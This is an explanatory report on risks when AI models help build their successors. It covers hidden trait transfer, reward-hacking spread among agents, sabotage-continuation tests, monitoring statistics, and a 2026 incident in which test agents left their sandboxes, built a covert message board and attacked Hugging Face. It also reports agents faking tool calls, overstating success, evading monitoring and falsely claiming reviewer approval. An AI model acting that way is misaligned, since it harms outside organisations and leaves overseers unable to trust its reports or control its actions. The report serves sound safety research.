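Checking the meaning of training data may not prevent a model's preferences from passing to the next model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model trained on paraphrases written by a teacher model whose favourite animal was the dolphin. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Testing the teacher may still reveal faults that inspecting its data misses.

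The effect may be too fragile to matter much in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised one model's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% using LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and adding a small set of new ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and mostly disappeared when they changed the general instructions at the start of the conversation.

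The effect can also occur without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in a small model while training all the parameters. They also measured how much a common origin matters. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had been trained on their text in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points.

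The risk therefore depends on how a company makes its next model. If N and N+1 are two versions of one pretrained model, N's data could carry hidden traits into N+1 quite easily. If N+1 starts from new random parameters, the data should carry over far fewer of them.

A model can also drift when it learns repeatedly from its own answers. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. In each round, one copy of the model saw a request with a harmless remark attached, such as "Excellent". A second copy saw the request without the remark and learned to predict the same words as the first. The updated model then taught the next round.

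Although the training began with safe answers, the models gradually became willing to help with harmful requests. On a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, Qwen3 14B's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. There was no such increase when the remark was "Do not help with my request". The effect was worse in larger models.

These results come from the point in training when the models were most misaligned. Each round was a single small update, so a whole experiment resembles one careless training run more than many generations of models. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the drift, though the researchers could find harmless ones that did.

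### Wrong results that others adopt

An agent can also harm the next model by drawing the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment, such as mistaking a lucky score for an improvement in the training recipe. If the team then uses that recipe for the next large run, the model may come out slightly worse even though the code has no bugs. Later experiments will compare new ideas with this weaker recipe, and agents that read the first agent's report may treat its conclusion as established.

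One of a group of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to change what the symbols in a theorem meant, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. This made an unproven conjecture trivially true, and the automatic grader accepted the proof. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

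In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with six commercial models. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code that targeted the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

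Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. He then put agents in teams where they could read their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, before there was any code to read, 33% of agents cheated, largely because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

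Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it, because they could still see how it passed the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked best if they arrived early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

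Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and left all work unlabelled. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share that cheated was 12% instead of 30%.

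The habit did not always last. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the other results come from one OpenAI model, so they may not apply to every company's agents.

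These agents' parameters never changed, so the experiments show cheating spreading within a generation, not from one generation to the next. Cheating could reach the next model if a company trained on the accepted work, but Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting misalignment. Bad habits also seem to have spread among agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

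### Deliberate sabotage

A misaligned model could also introduce faults on purpose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the eight routes to serious harm in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Several directly concern later models: a model might do poor work on safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use, or tamper with later models' training data.

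Sabotage is likely to be harder to find than an ordinary bug, because a capable saboteur would choose the places that reviewers check least, whereas bugs also appear in places they check carefully.

Anthropic tests whether a model will continue sabotaging research by giving it a partly completed task in which it appears to have already taken small steps to compromise the work. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Because the testers supply the first steps, these figures don't measure how often a model would start sabotaging real work. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

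### How faults could accumulate

A small model shows why the loop matters. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from any company. Suppose *n* new faults enter in each generation, on top of those inherited from the last one, and checks catch a share *d* of them all. Then

faults passed on = (faults inherited + *n*) × (1 − *d*)

The total stops changing when checks remove as many faults as enter. Setting the faults passed on equal to the faults inherited gives

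lasting stock = *n*(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

| New faults per generation (*n*) | Share caught (*d*) | Lasting stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 23 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 47 |

If agents double the amount of work, and with it the number of new faults, the number of faults passed on to each new model only doubles in the long run. If checks catch 30% of faults instead of 80%, that number grows more than ninefold. Both changes together raise it from 2.5 to 47, but this takes several generations. With both changes, a company that starts with no faults would pass on 14 after the first generation, 24 after the second and 39 after the fifth.

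The calculation assumes that every fault passes to the next generation unless someone catches it, that all faults are equally serious and equally easy to find, and that *n* and *d* never change. None of these assumptions is quite true. If half of the inherited faults disappear without being caught, because the company replaces old code and data, the stock of 47 faults falls to about 22.

More faults accumulate when some are much harder to find than others. Suppose each new model adds ten faults, and checks on each model have an 85% chance of catching each fault of nine kinds but only a 5% chance of catching one of the tenth kind. The average chance of catching a new fault is 77%. If that rate applied to every fault, the number remaining after checks would level off at about 3. With the actual rates, it levels off at about 21, and 19 of those are of the kind that checks rarely catch. Hidden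 traits in training data and deliberate sabotage would probably belong to this group.

In the basic model the stock always levels off. Anthropic raises a more serious possibility in its June essay, that rare misalignment in today's models could "compound as the models build their successors". For that to happen, existing faults would have to create new ones, as when a cheating model writes tests that reward cheating. If each inherited fault causes *g* additional faults, then

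faults passed on = (faults inherited × (1 + *g*) + *n*) × (1 − *d*)

The stock now grows without limit if (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1. If 30% of faults are caught, this happens when every ten old faults produce more than about four new ones. If 80% are caught, every ten would have to produce more than 40. Nobody has measured *g* for a real company, and *d* is also uncertain because human reviewers tend to miss faults.

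### Why faults may not accumulate

Models can add new faults, but they can also help catch a larger share of faults. The MiMo developers had an agent search their training tasks for ways to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the agent found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. The developers closed these gaps and reran the agent until it could no longer cheat on any task. At OpenAI, Codex helped trace the goblins to the faulty reward. At Anthropic, Claude helps catch faults through automated code reviews.

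Developers can also remove a fault once they know about it. OpenAI dropped the reward that favoured goblins and filtered goblins out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to avoid them. Model-written data can pass on good behaviour too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a well-behaved teacher model could correct a misaligned student model, even with data that matched the material behind the misalignment.

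Another approach tries to stop reward hacking from leading to worse behavior. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the test is acceptable, so that it does not learn to cheat against instructions. They leave this statement out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that such "inoculation" worked, as did preventing the cheating and adding more varied safety training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time with a similar instruction and hardly ever once the researchers removed it.

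However, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) failed to get the same protection from about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misalignment until a particular context brings it out. A company that tests a repaired model only in ordinary conversations might then record a fault as fixed and let the model help build the next one.

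If a repair to a current model fails and developers notice, they can still go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that they could lose these options if a misaligned system became far more capable than people and resisted correction.

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of harmful misalignment growing over several generations of models because each helped build the next. The closest case is OpenAI's goblins, an unintended habit that became more common over several releases. OpenAI says reused model answers were part of the mechanism. But the habit did little harm, and it began with a reward for a playful style rather than with a misaligned model.

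The higher rate of continued sabotage in Mythos Preview is a more worrying kind of fault, but there is no evidence that the model inherited it. A change in training or greater ability could also explain the rise. To tell these causes apart, a company would need to know which model produced each part of its training data and code. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends keeping such records as a defence against hidden traits, since developers could then test the model that wrote the data.

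## How does reliance on models change what overseers must do?

When people did all the research, overseers, who include a company's own safety and security staff as well as outside evaluators and governments, could concentrate on the product. They tested the finished model, advised on whether to release it and watched how customers used it. Now that models do much of the research, something can go badly wrong months before there is a finished model to test. Overseers therefore have work that hardly existed before, such as keeping records of which model wrote which training data.

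### Risk before release

A company uses a new model internally before releasing it to customers, and some research models are never released to customers. An agent inside the company may have access to training code, test results and other models' parameters, while a customer's agent usually works with the customer's own files. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through outside use.

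A release decision comes too late to address some of these risks. If an agent tampers with a model's training data in March, withholding the model from release in June protects customers, but the company may already have used it to help build the next one.

In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission. According to an AI-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it robust. Part of the evidence came from METR's analysis of 44 past incidents of misaligned behaviour by agents.

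### Overseeing the research process

Testing a finished model can miss faults that are obvious in the records of its development. For example, Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward function. This error was visible in the function's inputs but would have been hard to spot in the finished models' reasoning.

Overseers need to know what changed the training code, where the data came from, which tests ran, and which ones the team dropped after a bad result. They also need to know what each agent had access to. An agent that repairs a broken data pipeline at night needs permission to read logs, edit code and restart jobs, and those permissions would also let it change what a test records.

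Businesses handle a similar problem by separating duties, so that the employee who pays invoices cannot also approve them. AI companies can give agents separate permissions too, but someone has to keep track of those permissions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the lapses Anthropic disclosed in August included a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

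Agents can also misreport whether a check took place. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce itself, so the rates inside a frontier laboratory could be quite different. When an agent reports that a reviewer approved its work, overseers should still confirm the approval in the reviewer's own log.

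### When models check models

Models now do much of the checking as well, which can become circular, as in this hypothetical safety test. A company wants to know whether its new model would switch off monitoring that slows down a task. The company asks one instance of the model to write 200 test scenarios, a second to run and grade them, and a third to summarise the results. According to the summary, the model left the monitoring on in 99% of cases. A manager reads the summary and approves wider use.

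If this model tends to treat a reduction in logging as routine cleanup, the first instance may write scenarios only about switching monitoring off completely. The second may pass a run in which an agent cuts the logs to almost nothing, which leaves the third with no failure to report. The manager sees three stages of work that agree, but the same blind spot shaped all three.

Some oversight already relies on models. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the danger from Claude models. The review may well catch gaps in the argument, and it takes little effort. But it would be weak evidence that the models are safe, since a misaligned model could have a reason to approve the assessment, and a well-meaning one could make the same mistakes as the company.

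An automated check can miss things for more mundane reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company first used an agentic search to find about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and identified three incidents in them. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

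Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A scan that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time.

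### Independent and shared errors

Adding more checks works well when each one fails for its own reasons. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Running a check three times with copies of one model helps because output involves chance, and one copy may notice a line that another overlooks. But the copies have the same parameters, so if training never taught the model to recognise a certain fault, every copy will tend to miss it.

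Take a reviewer that still misses 10% of faults, but let 8% of all faults be of a kind that no copy can recognise. Each copy then misses about 2.2% of the remaining faults by chance. With three copies, the share missed is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.08, or 8%

Adding a second and third copy of the model reduces the share of faults missed only from 10% to 8%, and even a hundred copies could not reduce it further. Someone who assumed that the copies' errors were unrelated would expect 0.1%, which is 80 times too low. The 8% is invented. To estimate the real figure, a company would have to plant known faults and count how often several copies miss the same ones.

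A model from another company is probably a better second reviewer, since its developers chose different data and rewards. It is not fully independent, because frontier models learn from much of the same public text. People also share blind spots, especially if they trained together or read the same summary before looking at the evidence. A different kind of check is more useful, such as a record of network traffic, which does not depend on any model's reading of a transcript.

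Copies of a model can also influence or cooperate with one another, which is worse than making the same mistake separately. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheat even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A reviewer may also be persuaded by another agent's justification, particularly if the reviewer would have reasoned the same way.

### Anthropic's monitoring figures

Anthropic's September 2026 measurements cover how much AI R&D is performed by AI, how the company allocates its compute, and how well it can oversee agents' actions on its systems and intervene in them. About 30,000 agents run at once, so most of this oversight has to be automatic. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, adds that each agent may delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so an overseer may be several steps away from the agent that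 acts.

Anthropic's risk report divides the controls on internal use into blocking and asynchronous monitoring. Blocking controls work before an action takes effect. They include classifiers that stop suspicious actions, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what an agent can reach. Asynchronous monitoring examines what agents have already done.

A blocking classifier has to decide quickly, often from little context. Copying a file may look harmless until the agent sends the copy somewhere else an hour later. A monitor that reads the whole session afterwards can connect the two steps, but only after the agent has sent the file.

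One obvious statistic for such a system is its block rate, the share of proposed actions that it stops. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the classifier misses most of what they do wrong. If the system never blocks a harmless action by mistake, then

block rate = share of actions that are harmful × share of harmful actions caught

| | Harmful actions | Caught | Block rate | Harmful actions missed, per billion |
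|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved agents, good classifier | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 100,000 |
| Badly behaved agents, poor classifier | 0.9% | 10% | 0.09% | 8,100,000 |

These numbers are invented, but a billion is roughly how many decisions Anthropic's agents made in August. The two companies in the table would publish the same block rate, although one misses 81 times as many harmful actions as the other. False alarms make the rate even harder to interpret, because an inaccurate classifier could reach 0.09% by blocking only harmless work.

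Overseers need to know what share of harmful actions their monitors catch. A company can estimate this by having testers attempt such actions and counting how many get through. URIBurner reports that monitors in METR's pilot assessment caught more than 80% of harmful actions in artificial scenarios. A real agent trying to avoid notice might choose actions that no tester thought of, so the rate in practice could be lower.

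Even an accurate monitor can't catch problems in activity it doesn't check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security-minded reading of the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. Figures on blocked actions should therefore come with a figure for how much activity is checked.

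Anthropic also estimated how it used its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July. About 6% went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

A share of compute is a poor measure of safety effort on its own. Reading transcripts or tracing a training error can take weeks of skilled work but little compute, while the team may learn little from a large experiment that uses a lot of it. The share also depends on what someone decides to count as safety, and some work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A single week may also not be typical, since the start of a large training run would lower the safety share even if the safety teams carried on as before.

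Wheatley reports that Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, because outsiders could in principle count chips and inspect what runs on them. Outsiders have not yet done this for the 6%, and Anthropic dropped the check planned for METR's assessment.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a large group of agents during its safety testing. It was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, to test what several models could do. The agents broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

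OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to attempts to cheat on the tests. The tests included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, they found a way to leave one another messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work.

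Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the expected answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

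Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and some refused to join. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way took part.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds the affected service |
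| 8 July | Agents in the restarted tests set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, notifies Hugging Face and goes public |

Hugging Face made the intrusion public before the developer knew it was responsible. The security firm ElcomSoft notes that Hugging Face could not say at the time which model was behind the agent or who was running it. Dubach (2026) summarises Hugging Face's findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets that appeared related to benchmarks, along with internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found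 no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines in which other agents worked. They could have used that access to interfere with other experiments, so the incident threatened OpenAI's research as well as an outside company.

OpenAI had a monitor that could probably have prevented the worst of this, but it was not running on these tests. The monitor used models to read agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI already ran it on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this version has the benefit of hindsight because OpenAI had since tuned it to the kinds of behaviour in the incident. After the incident,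 OpenAI paused some of its training, and it now requires such monitoring whenever models of this capability use tools in training or evaluation.

The product's safeguards did not cover the laboratory either. When OpenAI later ran models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop by a factor of more than 100. Customers would therefore have used a much better-behaved system than OpenAI's researchers did, so the incident is a poor guide to how often the released product would attack anyone.

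OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to try it in the tests. An overseer who looked only at the finished model's scores would have missed the increase, and the agents' cheating made those scores unreliable.

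Overseers also need to check that the records of an agent's work are accurate. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes.

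Wijk and colleagues also had to use models to check models. The transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also instances of Sol. They found that the analyzing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done the investigation in six days without AI.

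Their independence was also limited because OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, though it removed little that mattered to their conclusions. How well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked was outside their scope, so the explanation of why the monitors were off comes only from OpenAI.

Other laboratories and evaluators had smaller incidents of the same type. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas in Anthropic's own four cases a misconfiguration had left it on. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report on agents that attempted exploits against Epoch AI's website during another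 organisation's alignment evaluation.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents and the UK one to poor operational security and to faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Most of these cases come from cybersecurity tests in which models are told to attack something and the usual safeguards are removed, so they overstate the danger from an agent writing ordinary code. The cases still show that a safety test can itself cause harm and needs its own containment and monitoring.

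### Safety that rests on limited ability

If monitoring has gaps, a company needs other reasons to think its models are safe. Anthropic's August case for its models' safety begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Several later claims depend on this one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that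 Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR later had for its study of acceleration. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

While a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, it is reasonable to base the case for its safety on that limit, because ability is easier to test than intention. A model that repeatedly fails at a hard task, even after researchers train it for that task, probably cannot do it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good intentions, since a misaligned model might behave well only because it recognises the test.

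However, companies are working to remove the very limits that this argument relies on. In a simple version of it,

risk = chance the model is dangerously misaligned × chance such a model could get past the controls

If, to use invented numbers, a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and a misaligned model has a 2% chance of getting past the controls, the risk is 0.2%. If the next model is no more likely to be misaligned but the chance of getting past the controls rises to 30%, the risk is 3%, fifteen times as high. To bring it back to 0.2%, the company would have to reduce the chance of misalignment from 10% to below 0.7% and be able to show that it had. METR's doubts about the evidence on alignment would then matter much more than they did in July.

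Better models could also make better monitors, which would keep the second factor low. That works only if monitoring improves as fast as the models' ability to evade it, and if the monitors do not share the blind spots of the models they watch.

Anthropic has raised its own rating of misalignment risk, which fits this argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised the rating to "low". According to ai.rud.is, it also kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy. Once a model gets the top score on a test, the test can no longer show that the model's abilities are limited.

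METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covers. At the pace TasteVal measured, the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments would more than double in that time. By the time outsiders confirm that a model is too limited to be dangerous, the company may therefore be using a considerably more capable one.

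## Why might a human in the loop be a weak safeguard?

When a company can no longer assume its models are too limited to do serious harm, it can still require a person to approve each step towards the next model. In March 2024, prominent scientists proposed a global rule of this kind after meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together researchers from China and the West. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

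The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forbids AI systems that could copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so the line covers a model that builds its successor. Approval means a person agrees beforehand. Assistance is a stronger condition because the AI must be unable to do the job alone. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the line. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks them to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

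There is a good case for requiring human approval. A frontier model needs a long training run on chips that the company controls, so there is a definite point at which someone can refuse, and one refusal is enough, whatever the agents recommend. The approver did not learn from the model's data and rewards, so they are less likely than another copy of the model to share its blind spots. The rule also doesn't require anyone to have solved the problem of giving models good aims.

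Relying on human approval assumes that the approver knows what they are approving. Critics argue that automation erodes this knowledge even if the approval step remains. Agents produce more than people can read, people lose the skill and habit of checking, and they increasingly learn about results from the models themselves. Competition also discourages careful review, which slows developers down.

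### More output than people can read

Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average about 10⁸ words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Lermen projects that this ratio will reach about a million by 2030 if computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows with it. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the ratio would still reach about 400,000.

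The estimate may be too high, because a thousand tokens a second is fast and real agents spend much of their time waiting for jobs to finish. Even if it is 100 times too high, a thousand full-time readers could read only about 1% of the output. The number of agents is plausible, since Anthropic already runs about three times as many.

However, nobody reads everything their human colleagues write either. A research manager looks at the plan, the main results and anything that seems odd. Lermen's estimate shows that people can see only a small part of the agents' work. Whether they can still oversee it depends on who selects that part and whether it includes the serious faults.

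*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured how review has changed in public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The data covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

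Over that period, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. People continued to review about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, but by June 2026 human comments per 1,000 lines on these changes had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level. For changes with signs of AI use, comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of that level.

These figures suggest that reviewers are overstretched rather than lazy. They seem to be giving slightly more attention than in 2024, but spreading it over nearly three times as much code. With 36% to 46% as many comments per line, that works out at 1.1 to 1.4 times as many comments per contributor as before. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled rates, and the comment rate covers only changes that somebody reviewed.

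Review comments are an imperfect measure of attention. AI-written code may be wordier, which lowers the number of comments per line even if the reviewer is just as careful. Automatic checks may also remove small mistakes before a person sees them. Bodkin and colleagues reasonably call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention.

The decline in review is clearer for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. Many of these accounts probably used automation tools. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later, or about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. These projects are all public, and a frontier company may have stricter rules. But Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company too. Bodkin and colleagues note that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described Anthropic's development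 process as one in which people step in only for exceptions.

### Losing the skill and habit of checking

A reviewer who has time to read a change also has to understand it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant can make the remaining human work harder. Operators who rarely run the process by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when the automation fails, which is when the process is hardest to control. Engineers who oversee training runs could end up in the same position. If agents fix every routine crash, the engineers see only the crashes the agents couldn't fix, without having practiced on easier ones.

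Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related effect on people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts, which are skills people also need to check code that a model has written.

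The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, so if the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the average AI user scored lower than about 77% of the people without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

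The gap was largest for questions on debugging. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
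| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first and last groups both let the model write their code, but the last group spent a few more minutes understanding it and scored more than twice as high. With only two to seven people in a group, the exact scores mean little. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have scored well whatever they did. Still, the results fit the view that delegation harms understanding most when people ask no questions about the work.

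The experiment lasted about an hour and involved an unfamiliar library, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. It also didn't test whether participants would miss a fault in a model's work. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents don't have to think about how to phrase each question, but they didn't test this.

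Two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies suggest that it is hard to keep people from relying on AI. In the first, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

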